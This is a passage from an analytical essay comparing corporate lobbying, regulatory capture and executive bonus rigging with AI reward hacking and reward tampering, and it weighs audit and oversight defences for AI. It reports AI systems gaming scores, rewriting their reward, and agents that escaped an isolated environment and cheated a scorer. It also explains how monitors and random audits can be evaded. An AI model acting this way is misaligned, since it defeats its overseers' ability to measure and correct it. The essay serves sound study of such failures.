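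Anthropic is an exception, since Amodei has called a federal override of state laws "too blunt". Stigler would predict this position if state rules do fall hardest on small firms. But someone who sincerely feared that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones would say the same thing. Supporting a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be much better evidence of sincerity than its $40 million in donations, which a company worth over a trillion dollars can easily afford.

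Leading the Future's record fits the second reading best. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", although its spokesman says it wants a strong national framework. It is unknown whether the group would accept a strict framework in exchange for overriding state laws, but this may become clear in the new Congress.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its executives have called for federal safety rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, funded a group that opposes many of the people proposing them. OpenAI says Brockman and his wife gave the money in a personal capacity. The company may sincerely want the rules while its president disagrees, or its public statements may be a response to public opinion, as its critics believe.

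### Is this capture?

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of these questions. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. Only the advocacy would normally show up in lobbying disclosures. These findings reflect what the experts believed, and the study did not measure how much any of these channels changed policy.

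Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies and their backers gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The center campaigns for stricter limits on political spending, and its total appears to combine donors who disagree about regulation. It published the report before the election, in which much of this spending was unsuccessful.

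Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift in policy from the public interest towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry meant to cause it. Intent is easier to show here because Leading the Future openly campaigns for pre-emption. But Congress has moved the other way, so the campaign has not produced the shift.

Colorado's case comes closer to regulatory capture. The state weakened its AI law after xAI sued to stop it, but the Justice Department had also sued, so the state might have given way without xAI. Anyone who calls this capture would also have to show that the original law served the public, which its opponents deny.

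Nvidia may be the strongest case. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The industry's intent and action are clear, and the policy moved in its favour. Whether the sales harm the public depends on how one weighs national security against trade, and Trump may have had his own reasons for allowing them.

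The test works less well when an industry wants the law to stay as it is. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. Forty-one senators are enough to stop a bill. If they did so at the industry's request, an investigator would have no change in federal law to explain.

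## How far does the comparison between firms and AI systems hold?

AI companies are firms, so the economics of lobbying applies to them directly. Applying it to the systems they build depends on comparing those systems to firms, and the comparison holds better in some respects than in others.

| What firms or their managers do | Counterpart in an AI system | What stays the same | How close the match is |
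|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tax loophole | Reward hacking | The rules and the score | Close |
| Publish false accounts | Tampering with inputs | The formula that uses them | Very close |
| Capture a regulator | Compromising an evaluator | The written rules | Close if the evaluator responds to persuasion |
| Lobby for a tariff | Changing a constraint | What the firm or system is trying to raise | Loose, if the comparison is with reward tampering |
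| Shape their own bonus formula | Tampering with the reward function | The work itself | The closest match for reward tampering |

### Loopholes, accounts and regulators

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded for points. It scored highly by circling targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. A company that moves its profits to a subsidiary with no staff also does something that the rules reward but lawmakers did not want. The company's lawyers know what the tax law was for, while the boat system probably had no concept of a race. This difference affects how much we blame them but not how the loophole works.

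False accounting matches input tampering even more closely. A manager whose bonus depends on profit can leave the bonus formula alone and report profits the company didn't make, just as the delivery agent can leave its counter alone and fake the van's location. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, point out that executives who can sell their shares whenever they like have a reason to misreport results and hide bad news.

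A captured regulator resembles a compromised evaluator only if the evaluator is a person or a model that can be persuaded. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Requests and career concerns can't sway a program that compares two numbers, so an AI system can get a wrong verdict from it only by exploiting the program's flaws or altering its code or inputs.

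### Why a tariff is an imperfect match

Lobbying resembles reward tampering because both change a rule instead of working within it. But the manufacturer wanted profit both before and after its tariff campaign. The tariff changed the conditions under which the manufacturer sold its goods, and the 3 million it gained was real money, whereas the delivery agent that edits its counter gets a reading of 100 without delivering anything extra.

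This difference affects which safeguards work. Everitt and colleagues analysed a design in which an agent judges the future by the reward function it has today, which removes the reason to edit the counter but not the reason to lobby. Suppose the delivery company bans evening deliveries. If the agent spent the first of five days persuading a manager to lift the ban, it could then deliver 15 parcels a day instead of 10.

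| Plan | Parcels delivered | Value under today's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every day | 50 | 50 |
| Get the ban lifted, then deliver | 60 | 60 |
| Edit the counter, then deliver | 40 | 40 |

The agent lobbies because lobbying leads to real deliveries and its reward function doesn't include the neighbours' sleep. Similarly, the manufacturer ignored its buyers' losses because its own objective didn't include them.

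One could still defend the stronger comparison by treating society as the designer and profit as the proxy reward. Laws and markets turn a firm's conduct into profit, and a tariff alters that process so that profit becomes a worse measure of what buyers gain. This describes the harm to the public reasonably well, but the firm's owners set its managers' goals, and the owners are pleased with the tariff. An employee who alters the measure their employer uses to reward them would be a closer match.

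### Executives and their own bonuses

A bonus formula turns an executive's performance into pay, much as a reward function turns behaviour into a score. A company's directors set the formula on behalf of its shareholders. Many financial economists assume that directors choose the pay that gives executives the best incentives for the money. Bebchuk and Fried call this the optimal contracting approach and argue that it leaves out managerial power, the influence executives have over the directors who set their pay.

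Shareholders usually vote on a single list of candidates for the board, and the chief executive helps decide who is on it. Directors of the 200 largest American companies earned $152,626 on average in 2001, and directors typically own few shares. A director who fights the chief executive over pay therefore risks a good position and gains almost nothing.

According to Bebchuk and Fried, the main limit on executive pay is "outrage", the embarrassment directors and executives suffer when outsiders notice excessive pay. Executives therefore prefer forms of pay that are hard to see. WorldCom lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, more than $400 million at 2.15 per cent interest, when he would have paid over 5 per cent elsewhere. On the full amount, the lower rate saved him more than $11 million a year, which did not appear in the company's pay tables.

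Bebchuk and Fried cite research in which chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20 to 40 per cent more. At companies where no outside shareholder owned at least 5 per cent, chief executives were paid more for luck, such as when a change in oil prices raised profits. In 2001 only about 5 per cent of the 250 largest American companies used share options that excluded even part of the gains from a rising market. Some of this may have other explanations, since a very able executive might get both the chair and higher pay. Bebchuk and Fried present managerial power as an addition to optimal contracting, not a replacement for it.

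Critics think the market for talent explains executive pay better than power over boards does. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* points out that the 25 highest-paid hedge fund managers regularly earn more than all 500 chief executives in the S&P 500 combined. Chief executives' power over their boards cannot explain why investors' pay has grown as fast as theirs or faster. *Executive Compensation* (2019) reports that competition for managers raises pay, while rules on corporate governance affect neither its level nor its structure. Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, argue that Bebchuk and Fried have not shown a systematic failure that needs reform. A 2017 survey by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, also titled *Executive Compensation*, concludes that no single view explains all the evidence.

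Much of this dispute is about how much executives earn, whereas the comparison with reward tampering depends on whether they change the formula that sets their pay. Morse, Nanda and Seru (2010) tested this directly in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* and argued that powerful chief executives get their boards to put more weight on whichever measure turned out better. For example, a board might set a bonus at 1 million multiplied by the average of two scores, one for profit and one for the share price, and later put 80 per cent of the weight on the higher score.

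| Year | Profit score | Share price score | Bonus with equal weights | Bonus with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 million | 1.24 million |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.00 million | 1.24 million |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 million | 0.92 million |

The executive gains every year, although the company does no better. The shift also reduces the penalty for a bad result, so the poor share price in the third year costs the executive 80,000 instead of 200,000.

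Using data on American firms from 1992 to 2003, Morse and colleagues estimated that such rigging explained 10 to 30 per cent of the link between incentive pay and performance. Firms where it happened went on to perform worse. But Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objected that nearly all firms change these contracts afterwards, not just those with powerful chief executives. After allowing for this, the extra change that Morse and colleagues had attributed to power fell by 55 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Morse and colleagues replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that sensible changes to contracts would not explain why the firms lost value.

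Bonus rigging is therefore the best match in kind, but the evidence that it is common is weaker than the evidence for lobbying. The match isn't exact, because the executive gets the directors to change the formula, so the closest AI counterpart is tampering with the human feedback that sets the reward function. An executive also wants money before anyone writes a contract, whereas it is unclear whether a trained system wants its reward at all.

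### Other differences

Lobbying is lawful, and some of it is worth listening to, since a company may know things the regulator needs to know. An AI system that tells its developers their test is faulty does something similar. If it alters the test itself, it takes the decision to change it away from them.

The standard for judging an AI system is also clearer in one respect. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture needs a definition of the public interest, which people dispute, while the delivery agent's designers can say that they wanted parcels to reach customers. However, designers don't foresee every situation, so their intent has gaps. Their intent may also conflict with the public interest. For example, a system that helped its developer weaken a safety law, as the developer intended, would not be tampering by this standard.

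Firms in an industry compete, and each would like the others to pay for lobbying. When the manufacturer's tariff benefited ten equal firms, the one that paid for the campaign lost 700,000. If ten copies of an AI model shared a single goal, the copy that did the work would count the whole 3 million as a gain. Collective action is therefore easier for copies that share a goal than for firms. If each copy cares only about its own score, it has the same reason as a firm to leave the work to others. In the Hugging Face incident, more than half of the agents cooperated in the attack but the rest, for whatever reason, did not.

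Developers can inspect an AI system much more closely than a regulator can inspect a firm. They can run the same test a thousand times, compare versions from different stages of training and retrain the model, whereas nobody can rerun Boeing's decisions with a different regulator. But inspection is less useful if it comes after the damage, and AI systems can act quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only four hours to find a way to cheat throughout their test, while a tariff campaign can take years.

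Firms also face many rule-makers. If a company needs approval from a legislature, an agency and a court, and has an independent 50% chance with each, its chance of getting all three is one in eight. A reward function usually has one owner, so one successful intrusion may be enough to change it. The owner can also repair it without anyone else's approval, whereas Congress took two years to correct a tax error that everyone acknowledged. But having many rule-makers helps a firm that only wants to block a new rule, because it needs to win over just one of them.

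### Can an AI system have a duty not to exploit flaws?

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) wrote in *A Friedman doctrine* that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much profit as they can get without breaking society's basic rules, including both law and ethical custom. He also described the limit on profit-seeking as staying within the "rules of the game", without deception or fraud.

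Friedman's principle forbids false accounts, and ethical custom may forbid some loopholes. It is less clear whether a firm may try to change the rules. Friedman wanted "open and free competition", which a tariff restricts, and he criticized business leaders who asked for price controls. Yet he accepted that a large employer might profit from spending money to improve a small town's government. A firm could follow his principle by obeying every rule and still lobby to remove the inconvenient ones.

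The philosopher Joseph Heath demands more of managers. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up his view as "Do not exploit market failures". A market failure occurs when the conditions of the first welfare theorem don't hold and the market produces a less efficient result. Heath concludes that managers should, for example, reduce the costs they impose on bystanders and compete only through price and quality. Read literally, the last rule forbids the manufacturer's campaign for a tariff, because a tariff defeats foreign rivals without making the product cheaper or better.

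Endörfer and Larue think Heath's duty is either too demanding or too weak. Managers can't know what a perfectly competitive market would have produced, so they can't reliably act as if they were in one. If they only have to make deals that benefit both sides, the duty hardly restrains them. Endörfer and Larue propose a narrower rule against exploiting failures that foreseeably cause serious harm, along with a ban on discrimination. Bennett (2022) argues in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* that uncertainty and vague concepts leave managers far more discretion than Heath's view seems to allow, and that they should seek democratic guidance in using it.

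The equivalent duty for an AI system would be not to exploit flaws in its scoring process or alter that process. Developers could impose this duty more easily than governments could impose Heath's duty on firms. A firm that gives up a profitable tactic may lose business to rivals that keep using it, but a developer can train the same duty into every copy of a model.

The ban on altering the scoring process is easier to define than the ban on exploiting flaws, because developers can list the files, logs and people that the system must leave alone. The ban on exploiting flaws has the same problem as Heath's duty, since following it requires knowing what the designers would have wanted. The language model that searched regulations for gaps failed to identify most of the loopholes it found as exploitative. Training a system to follow a duty also requires scoring its compliance, which gives it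 another score to exploit. When Denison and colleagues retrained their models not to game their scores, the models still sometimes tampered with their reward.

### Filling the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think economists and lawyers have already studied the underlying problem. A perfect contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, writing the terms costs money, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Designers can't write a perfect reward function for similar reasons, so poor engineering only partly explains the errors in reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

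In their main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases will walk around it, because law and custom fill the gap. She knows that if she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

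They conjecture that AI systems will need the same help from outside the reward function. Programming in fixed values wouldn't work, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured people, the worker should hurry and risk the vase. A system would instead need to predict what the people around it would consider wrong, and count that against an action.

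Executives have these social instincts, yet many companies still hid part of their executives' pay. Bebchuk and Fried cite evidence that chief executives received smaller raises after critical press coverage, so disapproval has an effect. But the disapproval came only after outsiders noticed the pay, which made hiding it attractive. A system that predicts disapproval could similarly learn either to avoid the act or to avoid discovery. Training that penalizes only the wrongdoing people notice would reward both.

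Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain where the comparison with employees is weakest. A worker has her own aims, so the contract has to give her a reason to pursue the employer's. Designers choose an AI system's goal, so in principle it has no competing aims. A conflict still arises if the reward function differs from what people want, because the system then succeeds by a measure they don't share.

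In 2018, they considered it speculative that AI systems would rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to study a scorer came close to doing this, although the investigators couldn't establish what the agents were aiming for.

### Possible or likely?

Executives who shape their own bonuses show that an optimizer can respond to a measure by changing it, but we can't infer from their example how often AI systems will do the same.

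One hypothesis is that any sufficiently capable optimizer will alter the measure it is judged by if it can. Another is that only people do this, because they have ambitions before anyone gives them a target. Both predict that some executives will rig their bonuses, so evidence about executives can't favour one over the other. Denison and colleagues' experiment favours the first, because their language model occasionally rewrote its reward function, and the second predicts that no language model will. The experiment doesn't show whether most capable systems would.

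The comparison is more useful as a source of experiments. For example, Wang, Du and colleagues tested Becker's theory of crime on language models.

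## Which defences against capture carry over to AI?

Most defences against capture make influence harder to gain, harder to hide or less rewarding. Whether a defence carries over to AI depends on whether the AI has the traits that make the defence work on people and firms. A fine, for example, deters only someone who minds losing money.

### Rules that are hard to change

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people should settle some questions in a constitution, which needs wide agreement to change, and let legislatures work within it. When people vote on a rule for all future tariffs, they don't know which side they will be on, so they have more reason to want a fair rule than when they vote on a single tariff and know whether it will help them.

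A hard rule also lowers the expected return on lobbying. The manufacturer's campaign for a tariff was a better investment than buying a machine whenever its chance of success was above 40 per cent. If a constitution required a two-thirds majority for any tariff, and this cut the chance from 60 per cent to 30, the campaign's expected return would fall from 1.8 million to 0.9 million. The firm would then buy the machine, which returns 1.2 million.

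The evidence for hard rules as a defence is mostly historical. The United States Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the courts still enforce the ban. But it allows taxes on imports, which industries have lobbied for since the country began, so they still had a way to get protection. Hard rules also preserve mistakes. The amendment that banned alcohol took effect in 1920, and repealing it required another amendment, in 1933.

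Developers can keep a reward function where the AI system can't write to it, and require two people to approve any change. This should cost them less in rigidity than a constitution costs a country. The citizens whom a constitution binds are also the ones who must amend it, whereas developers can lock the system out and keep the key. (An agent that judges its plans by today's reward function has a similar stability built in, but it may resist correction.)

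The lock is only as secure as the software around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The lock is also weaker if the system writes much of its developer's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, because the system may then be working on the lock.

### Several overseers

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that dividing information between regulators can make capture harder, because each has less power to favour the firm.

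A variation on the dam example simplifies the reasoning. With one supervisor, a firm whose cost is low would pay up to 10b million to hide the proof, so Congress must offer the supervisor at least that much to reveal it. Now suppose two supervisors look independently, each has an even chance of finding proof, and neither knows what the other found. Silencing one helps the firm only if the other found nothing, which happens half the time. The firm would therefore pay at most 5b million to silence one, so a reward of 5b million for each is enough. Congress still expects to pay 2.5b million in rewards, but when the cost is low it now gets proof three times in four instead of one time in two.

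The advantage depends on the other supervisor being honest. If the firm has already bribed one supervisor, the other's silence is again worth the full 10b million to the firm.

Developers can easily add a second AI judge, but making it independent of the first is harder. Two copies of one model will usually make the same mistakes, and different models can share a blind spot. Neither of the reward models Wang and colleagues used marked down answers that agreed with a user's error, so comparing their scores would not have exposed those answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using a group of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. AI overseers might also communicate when they shouldn't, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did on their message board.

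### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period stops officials from working for the industry they regulated, or lobbying their old colleagues, for a year or more after they leave. The longer the wait, the less a future job is worth as a reward for leniency. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that in American states with such rules, fewer public utility commissioners moved to private jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms than in states without them. The rules may not have caused these differences, but the pattern fits the worry that such bans drive away good staff.

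Disclosure seems to help when the public can see it. Simeon Djankov and colleagues (2010) studied the rules on politicians' finances in 175 countries and found less corruption where the public had access to the declarations, but not where politicians reported only to parliament. But disclosure backfired in a laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005). Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to reveal this gave even more inflated advice, and the participants didn't discount it enough.

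A cooling-off period would not affect a language model that judges other models, because the model has no career. It could still apply to professional AI testers who hope to work for a developer. Disclosure applies to both human testers and model judges. For example, a developer can reveal that its judge comes from the same family as the model being judged. The coin experiment suggests that readers may not know how much to adjust for that relationship.

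### Independent payment of auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system.

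The researchers randomly divided 473 plants between the old system and the new one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Engineers took measurements at plants under the old system too, so the researchers could compare both sets of audit reports with the engineers' readings.

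Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the false reports came from the arrangement and not just from a few dishonest firms.

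The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement would achieve alone. The plants also had a reason to care about the reports because the regulator punished the worst polluters. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

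This defence carries over well to companies that build AI, because they also have something to hide and hire auditors. Repeat measurement also suits AI monitors, since people can re-examine a random sample of a monitor's verdicts. But AI tests are less settled than chimney measurements, where two engineers should get similar numbers. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test.

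### Random audits

In Becker's model of crime, the chance of catching offenders and the size of the fine are substitutes. Suppose illegal dumping saves a factory 100. If inspectors catch half of all dumpers, a fine above 200 deters dumping, and if they catch one in a hundred, the fine must be above 10,000. Raising a fine costs much less than inspecting more often, so the cheapest deterrent in the model is rare inspections with very large fines. However, a factory that can't pay 10,000 has little reason to fear the fine.

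Real offenders seem to respond strongly to the chance of detection. In Benjamin Olken's (2007) study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced the share of spending that went missing by 8 percentage points. Frequent mild audits also worked better than rare severe ones when Wang and colleagues trained language models.

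*ReplayAudit* (2026) works out the penalty needed when a company pays an outside firm to train its model. If P is the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and Λ the penalty, cheating doesn't pay when

Λ/G > (1 − P)/P

Small cheats are the hardest to deter with random audits. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 records at random has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single false one, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter it. If ten records are false, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough.

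This reasoning applies to AI companies, but less clearly to AI systems. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), incentives can control an AI system only if it has preferences, just as speeding fines work because drivers dislike paying them. Training penalties can reduce a behaviour even in a system without preferences, but only when someone detects the behaviour. A system with preferences may have little to lose, for instance if its developer is about to replace it anyway. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that those who lose least from detection are the last to be deterred, and that deterring everyone at a single audit rate is worthwhile only if audits cost almost nothing. According to *Blindfold* (2026), Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) shows that random oversight deters an agent capable of concealment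 only if the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit is coming.

### Who chooses the auditors of AI?

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers of the most advanced models must be audited every year from 2028. But according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

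The law's safeguards include requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Publication may help, since outsiders can compare an auditor's reports with later accidents. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a modest framework could pass easily. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry. California's AB 1405 would register AI auditors without settling who pays them.

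An annual audit can also miss many faults. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore has a 32 per cent chance of finding a particular fault in one year and a 69 per cent chance over three.

The companies' voluntary arrangements are closer to continuous inspection. In September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,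 which METR may criticize in public.

METR's funding makes it unusually independent. It is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research* page, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free model use. But it still depends on the developer for information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

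Accenture has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies also already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access is narrower than Altman promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees whom the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen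 the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the pledge.

OpenAI presents its programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the whole system. The accord creates no legal requirements and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so the industry will largely write its own.

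| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, which retains the auditor | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
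| White House accord | Each company | Left to each company | No |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Even that doesn't guarantee strictness, since American state examiners were more lenient than federal ones towards the same banks.

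Copying the Gujarat design would mean assigning evaluators to developers at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Few organizations can do this work, so there would be few evaluators to assign at first, and developers would worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. A common fund seems easier, because it needs only a levy on developers. The government would still have to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch with paying them all in advance and taking the money back if they miss wrongdoing. A bounty attracts good inspectors while unsafe behaviour is common, but they earn less from it as companies become safer.

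### Institutions inside the system

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building the defences into an AI system's structure. He compares training by human feedback to a city without property rights, where only constant policing keeps order. His alternative is a system of five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for limited computing resources. If some modules invent a fact, the knowledge module detects the conflict with its records, and the modules responsible get fewer resources next time, which should make honesty the strategy that loses them the least.

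People would decide which modules exist, set how strongly each one restrains the others, and watch the balance between them. If one module took a growing share of resources without performing better, Chai would treat that as a sign of rent-seeking.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its weakest step is the claim that dishonesty will put the system at a disadvantage. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, inventing details carried no penalty because the judge couldn't measure the loss of accuracy. Chai's modules would need a reliable way to measure that loss, a problem reward models already have. Learning also changes the strength of the restraints between modules, so a system could gradually loosen its own rules if no one noticed.

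Chai concedes much of this. He expects designers to have biases, modules to sometimes settle into bland and useless answers, and people to still be needed as supervisors. His advice to "design for correctability, not for correctness" puts more weight on amendment than Brennan and Buchanan did, and makes it more important who may amend the rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for researchers to systematically compare institutional arrangements among AI agents, which would be a way to test whether any of these structures restrain behaviour as intended.
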